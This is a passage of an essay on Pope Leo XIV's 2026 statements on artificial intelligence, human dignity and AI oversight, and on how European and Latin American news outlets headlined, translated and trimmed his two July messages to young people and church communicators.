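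An atheist could instead base worth on the capacity to feel, which babies have and chatbots, as far as anyone knows, do not. This is a respectable foundation, and it would support most of what Leo wants for the benefit claimant and the patient. But unlike the Church's view, it would include animals and leave out embryos too young to feel anything. The Dicastery holds that the unborn child has complete dignity. That disagreement matters a great deal for abortion law but little for a rule about benefit claims.

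The Universal Declaration shows that people can agree on rights without agreeing on their basis. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who contributed to UNESCO's study of human rights in the late 1940s, reported that people with opposed beliefs could accept the same list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

### What Leo told legislators and scientists

On 21 August 2026, Leo spoke to the International Catholic Legislators Network, whose annual meeting was on human dignity and AI. He told the legislators that their task was to guide innovation wisely, not to hinder it. He wanted laws that protect users from exploitation, preserve privacy, make the use of new technologies transparent and strengthen democratic institutions. Citing paragraphs 106 and 107 of the encyclical, he asked for independent oversight at local, national and international level, so that no single ideology or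 interest determines the values built into AI.

He also applied dignity to whole countries and to families. He said that poorer nations may come to depend on the technology of richer ones, and that innovation could then become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism". He also said AI must not erode the family, whether through simulated relationships, content that "distorts desire" or business models that leave households insecure. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV warns against AI eroding families and human dignity* put the family first in its headline. This part of the speech rests on more than the equal worth of persons. A secular legislator could vote to protect users from exploitation but doubt that the state should promote marriage, which the pope also asked for. Leo endorsed no particular bill, so members of the network could probably cite him both for and against the same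 one.

On 30 October, Leo XIV spoke to a more technical audience. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, had organised a meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and the participants included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. He told them that the future of AI is not fixed, and that people have a responsibility to guide its applications, change them and, when necessary, refuse them. He said a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. This goes further than the cases above because it concerns what laboratories should build as well as how others use it.

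He then rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood, which he thinks would obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". His practical concern is sound, because if a company could assign blame to its own software, the woman refused a benefit would have no one she could usefully sue. But this concern doesn't establish that an AI system could never have interests of its own. Leo bases that view on the claim in paragraph 99 that these systems experience nothing, which would need a separate argument to convince someone who doubted it.

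Pope Leo called building institutions perhaps the most urgent challenge. He said that many of the ethical principles are already known, and that the world now needs bodies to put them into practice. According to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), he asked for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", with remedies for people whom AI harms. His call for institutions is also his best reply to the charge of vagueness. The principle of human dignity doesn't determine how many seconds an officer needs for each target, but a regulator or a court can set a figure, hear complaints about it and change it.

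Leo also encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

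## How Italian, Slovak and Irish media reported the messages

Most people who heard of the two July messages probably learned of them from a news report, or just its headline. Italian outlets covered both messages, and the Slovak news agency TASR covered the one to Fortaleza. No Irish report of either has been found, though Irish readers could read English-language reports from Catholic agencies online.

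Vatican News, the Holy See's own outlet, published an Italian article on each message. These are official accounts, not independent reporting. Zazoom, an Italian aggregator, copies the headlines and opening lines of other sites' articles. Zazoom Social News' *Leone ai giovani* (2026) has the opening of the Vatican News article on Fortaleza, and *Il Papa* (2026) has the opening of the one on Santiago, by Giovanni Zavatta. Zazoom also carried the openings of two other articles on Fortaleza, *Papa Leone ai giovani* (2026) from the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore and *Papa Leone XIV ai giovani* (2026) from the news site Il Difforme. Both quote the pope in the same Italian words, so their writers probably used the Vatican's translation or one agency's copy of it.

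Alessandro Giuliani wrote *Papa Leone ai giovani* for La Tecnica della Scuola, a site about schools. Valledaostaglocal.it, a regional site in the Aosta Valley, covered the Santiago message in *Leone XIV* (2026). The Slovak article, *Pápež vyzýva mladých ľudí, aby používali AI disciplinovane* (2026), is copy from the news agency TASR on its own site, Teraz.sk.

For comparison, Kathpress wrote its own short report for Austrian readers. Cardiel's article first appeared in Spanish at ACI Prensa, and its sister service EWTN News translated it into English. The Brazilian daily Gazeta do Povo translated the English version into Portuguese and gave it a new headline, *Papa Leão XIV alerta jovens sobre perigo da inteligência artificial* (Cardiel, 2026).

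The last column of the table covers only the headline and any summary or opening lines of the Italian and Slovak articles, but it covers the other three articles in full.

| Outlet and date | Headline, with translation | Message | Audience and place named | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vatican News, 26 July, via Zazoom Social News | "Leone ai giovani: usate i social e l'intelligenza artificiale con moderazione e disciplina" (Leo to the young: use social media and artificial intelligence with moderation and discipline) | Fortaleza | Young people at the Halleluya Festival, Fortaleza | The advice to pray |
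| Il Sole 24 Ore, 26 July, via Zazoom Social News | "Papa Leone ai giovani: attenti ai social, proiettano in un mondo irreale" (Pope Leo to the young: beware of social media, they project people into an unreal world) | Fortaleza | Participants in the Halleluya Festival, Fortaleza | AI, from the headline; prayer and mission |
| Il Difforme, 26 July, via Zazoom Social News | "Papa Leone XIV ai giovani: Usate i social con saggezza, proiettano mondo irreale" (Pope Leo XIV to the young: Use social media wisely, they project an unreal world) | Fortaleza, with the Angelus | Young people at an unnamed festival in "Fortelenza"; Castel Gandolfo | AI, from the headline; Acutis and the rest of the faith content |
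| La Tecnica della Scuola, 27 July | "… usate social e IA moderatamente … prendono il posto dei veri valori" (use social media and AI in moderation … they take the place of true values) | Fortaleza | Young people; no place | The festival, Brazil and Christ, from the headline |
| Vatican News (Zavatta), 28 July, via Zazoom Social News | "Il Papa: ogni strumento tecnologico sia al servizio della verità e del bene" (The pope: may every technological tool be at the service of truth and the good) | Santiago | Church communicators and academics at the Catholic university in Santiago | Human dignity, from the headline |
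| Valledaostaglocal.it, 29 July | "Leone XIV: L'intelligenza artificiale sia al servizio della verità e della dignità umana" (Leo XIV: May artificial intelligence be at the service of truth and human dignity) | Santiago | The church communication seminar, Santiago | The prayer to the Holy Spirit |
| Teraz.sk (TASR), 27 July | "Pápež vyzýva mladých ľudí, aby používali AI disciplinovane" (Pope calls on young people to use AI in a disciplined way) | Fortaleza | Young people; Castel Gandolfo | Brazil, social media, all faith content |
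| Kathpress, 26 July | "Papst warnt Jugendliche vor Scheinwelten von Sozialen Medien und KI" (Pope warns young people about illusory worlds of social media and AI) | Fortaleza | Participants in the festival, Fortaleza | Acutis, prayer, mission |
| EWTN News (Cardiel), by 28 July | "Pope Leo XIV: Use AI prudently because it can project 'an unreal world'" | Fortaleza | Participants in the Halleluya Festival, Fortaleza | Social media, from the headline; the advice to pray |
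| Gazeta do Povo (Cardiel), 28 July | "Papa Leão XIV alerta jovens sobre perigo da inteligência artificial" (Pope Leo XIV alerts young people to danger of artificial intelligence) | Fortaleza | As in EWTN News | As in EWTN News |

Headlines about the same sentence often mentioned only one part of its phrase "social media and AI". Il Sole 24 Ore and Il Difforme mentioned social media, while TASR, EWTN and Gazeta do Povo mentioned AI.

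### From advice to warning

Translations barely changed the pope's verb. Il Sole 24 Ore printed *vi consiglio* in Italian, Kathpress used *ich rate euch* in German, and El Catolicismo, the newspaper of the archdiocese of Bogotá, used *les aconsejo* in *León XIV pide prudencia en el uso de la IA*. All three mean "I advise you". None of the headlines in the table uses the verb. In their headlines, TASR had the pope "calling on" young people, Il Sole 24 Ore told them to beware, Kathpress had him "warning" them, and Gazeta do Povo had him alerting them to a "danger".

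"Warns" is defensible, because the pope's reason for moderation is a harm. Kathpress specified immoderate use in its opening sentence, but its headline was too short to include "immoderate", so it seems to link the illusion to any use of social media and AI. The agency also wrote that he described "with urgent words" the dangers of uncontrolled dealings with networks and algorithms. The pope's sentence didn't mention algorithms, and "I advise you" isn't especially urgent.

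Gazeta do Povo went further, with a headline that presents AI itself as the danger and leaves out social media. But the article begins by saying that the pope encouraged young people to use both with prudence, and it never uses the word *perigo* (danger). A Brazilian who read only the headline would have thought the pope opposed AI, when he had just told a crowd in Brazil how to use it.

Headline writers also hardened the message, through smaller changes. The Italian text says these tools "can project us" (*possono proiettarci*) into an unreal world. Il Sole and La Tecnica della Scuola dropped "can", which turned a risk into a regular effect. Il Difforme dropped "us into" as well, so in its headline social media project an unreal world, as if onto a screen. EWTN's headline has a similar slip, which probably started in Spanish, because El Catolicismo printed the same headline on 27 July above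 a text that matches Cardiel's almost sentence for sentence. That text uses the verb *sumergirnos* (to submerge us), so the headline doesn't match the quotation below it. Kathpress used the most forceful verb, *katapultieren* (to catapult).

La Tecnica della Scuola wrote in its headline that social media and AI "take the place of true values". This is an error, because the pope said that the ephemeral, mere appearances and deception do so. The error matters because a teacher might reasonably conclude from the headline that a pupil who uses a chatbot has already replaced her values with it.

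Leo addressed Brazilians in Portuguese, but Gazeta do Povo translated his quotations back into Portuguese from English. ACI Prensa had reported his words in Spanish, and EWTN had translated the Spanish into English. The meaning mostly survived, but all three versions of the article wrongly credit John Paul II with the line that Christ takes nothing away and gives everything. John Paul made "Do not be afraid" famous, but the line about Christ is Benedict XVI's.

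### How the faith content dropped out

The pope left technology until near the end of the Fortaleza message, but reporters reversed that order. Cardiel put AI in her first sentence and mentioned the confessions, conversions and vocations only after quoting the advice in full. Kathpress kept only the advice and a few lines about the festival. It therefore omitted even Acutis, who was the reason the pope brought up technology. TASR's headline and summary don't show that the message was religious, except by saying that a pope sent it.

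How much religious content reached readers seems to have depended mainly on how much text the outlet ran, rather than on whether its editors were secular. Kathpress, a Catholic agency, left out Christ. Gazeta do Povo, a general newspaper, kept Cardiel's account of the pope's preaching because it printed a syndicated article in full.

Editors had good reasons to lead with the sentence linking Leo, AI and teenagers, which was the news in an otherwise familiar greeting. Popes regularly tell young Catholics to be missionaries, but Leo had published an encyclical on AI two months earlier. Zazoom's page for Il Difforme shows a post about why the encyclical had become one of the summer's bestsellers in Italy. The day before the Fortaleza message came out, Kathpress ran a story in which Cardinal Reinhard Marx of Munich said an autonomous AI attack had confirmed the pope's concern.

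Other Catholic editors emphasized different points. The Austrian site kath.net led with the pope's call to take inspiration from Acutis in *Leo an brasilianische Jugendliche* (kath.net, 2026). It called him "sl.", apparently short for *selig* (blessed), although Leo had made him a saint ten months earlier. For Angelus News, Mares (2026) covered the videos to Brazil, Peru and Portugal together in *Pope Leo XIV to South American youth*, with a headline about "holy rebelliousness" taken from the Peruvian video. The Italian agency ACI Stampa also combined the three, and ran a headline urging young people to stay close to Jesus through prayer.

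ACI Stampa's choice best helps readers understand the sentence on AI, which follows the pope's advice to persevere in prayer. Cardiel's article is much fuller than the others in the table, but it leaves out the passage on prayer, which explains the word "disciplined". Without it, her readers could easily have thought the pope was talking about screen time.

### What happened to the Santiago letter

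Reporters had less text to work with for the letter, and their changes are subtler. Catholic Culture's English quotation from the letter has "every tool". Zavatta's headline has "every technological tool". Valledaostaglocal.it uses "every technological innovation" in its article summary and "artificial intelligence" in its headline, inside quotation marks. None of the reported passages from the letter contains the sentence quoted in that headline. The editor may have meant the marks to signal a paraphrase, as Italian headlines often do, but a reader could fairly take the sentence as the pope's words.

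Zazoom's summary of Zavatta's article also turns a wish into an obligation, changing *sia* ("may it be") to *deve essere* ("must be"). It attributes the statement to the pope without mentioning that Cardinal Parolin signed it, although Parolin's name is in the article's opening lines, which Zazoom reproduces directly below the summary.

Spanish-language headline writers turned the pope's prayer to the Holy Spirit into an instruction. In the headline of the Vatican News report that El Pregonero reprinted, he tells the participants to face the challenges of AI (*afronten los desafíos*) with wisdom and responsibility. El Catolicismo's *Afronten los desafíos de la IA con sabiduría y responsabilidad* put the same command in quotation marks. Benavides (2026), *Papa León XIV pide afrontar la inteligencia artificial con sabiduría y responsabilidad*, a short paraphrase for the Colombian site HSB Noticias,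 omits both the Holy Spirit and Parolin. This is how the faith content dropped out of the Santiago coverage, starting with the Holy See's own outlet. The letter's practical advice is much the same as the headlines', but its tone is humbler because Leo was asking the Holy Spirit to help the communicators.

Catholic Culture was the most careful of these outlets, and named Parolin as the writer throughout.

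### How two texts could look like one speech

Someone who followed the story through headlines could easily have mistaken the messages for a single event. In TASR's headline, the pope called on young people to use AI with discipline, and the one-sentence summary beneath it placed "the American pope" at his residence in Castel Gandolfo. The Vatican News headline was about tools serving truth and named no place or audience. A reader who saw the TASR article on Monday 27 July and the Vatican News headline the next day might have concluded that the pope had given a speech at Castel Gandolfo asking young people to use AI with discipline and in the service of truth.

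TASR's summary was accurate about where the pope was, because Leo was still due to leave Castel Gandolfo that day, but readers will naturally take this as the place where he spoke. The article's keywords include *videoposolstvo* (video message), which would have cleared up the misunderstanding for readers who noticed it.

Italian coverage could more directly lead readers to the same mistake. Il Difforme put the Brazilian video and the pope's Sunday Angelus address at Castel Gandolfo in the same opening paragraph. It distinguished them, but they had similar themes, since he criticised consumer society in the address and the confusion of appearances with true values in the video. A listing on MSN did not distinguish them. It put Il Sole 24 Ore's exact headline about social media above text that begins "during the Angelus at Castel Gandolfo" and goes on to the Middle East. Zazoom had copied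 Il Sole's article before noon, before the pope began the Angelus, so somebody must have added the address later and kept the headline. Valledaostaglocal.it avoided the problem by covering the Angelus in a separate article on 27 July.

The wording also added to the confusion. In Italian, the pope advises young people to use these tools *con saggezza*, "with wisdom", while the English version has "well". He also asks for wisdom in the Santiago letter. Similar headlines had been appearing for months. Zazoom links to one from May in which Leo wants every technological innovation directed towards the truth about humanity, and another from 8 July in which the Holy See wants technological progress to serve everyone.

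The Philippine site Interaksyon ran the EWTN article on 30 July, and the Diocese of Saskatoon's news site ran it on 31 July with "recently" added to the first sentence. Readers there could have thought that the pope had returned to the subject after writing to Santiago. Several reports of the Fortaleza message were copies of one article, so their agreement did not confirm its claims.

The original texts contradict the composite story on almost every point. Leo's address at Castel Gandolfo did not mention AI, and he gave the advice to young people in a video message to Brazil, wherever he filmed it. He asked church communicators, not young people, for tools to serve truth, and the reported passages of the letter to them contain no advice about moderation.
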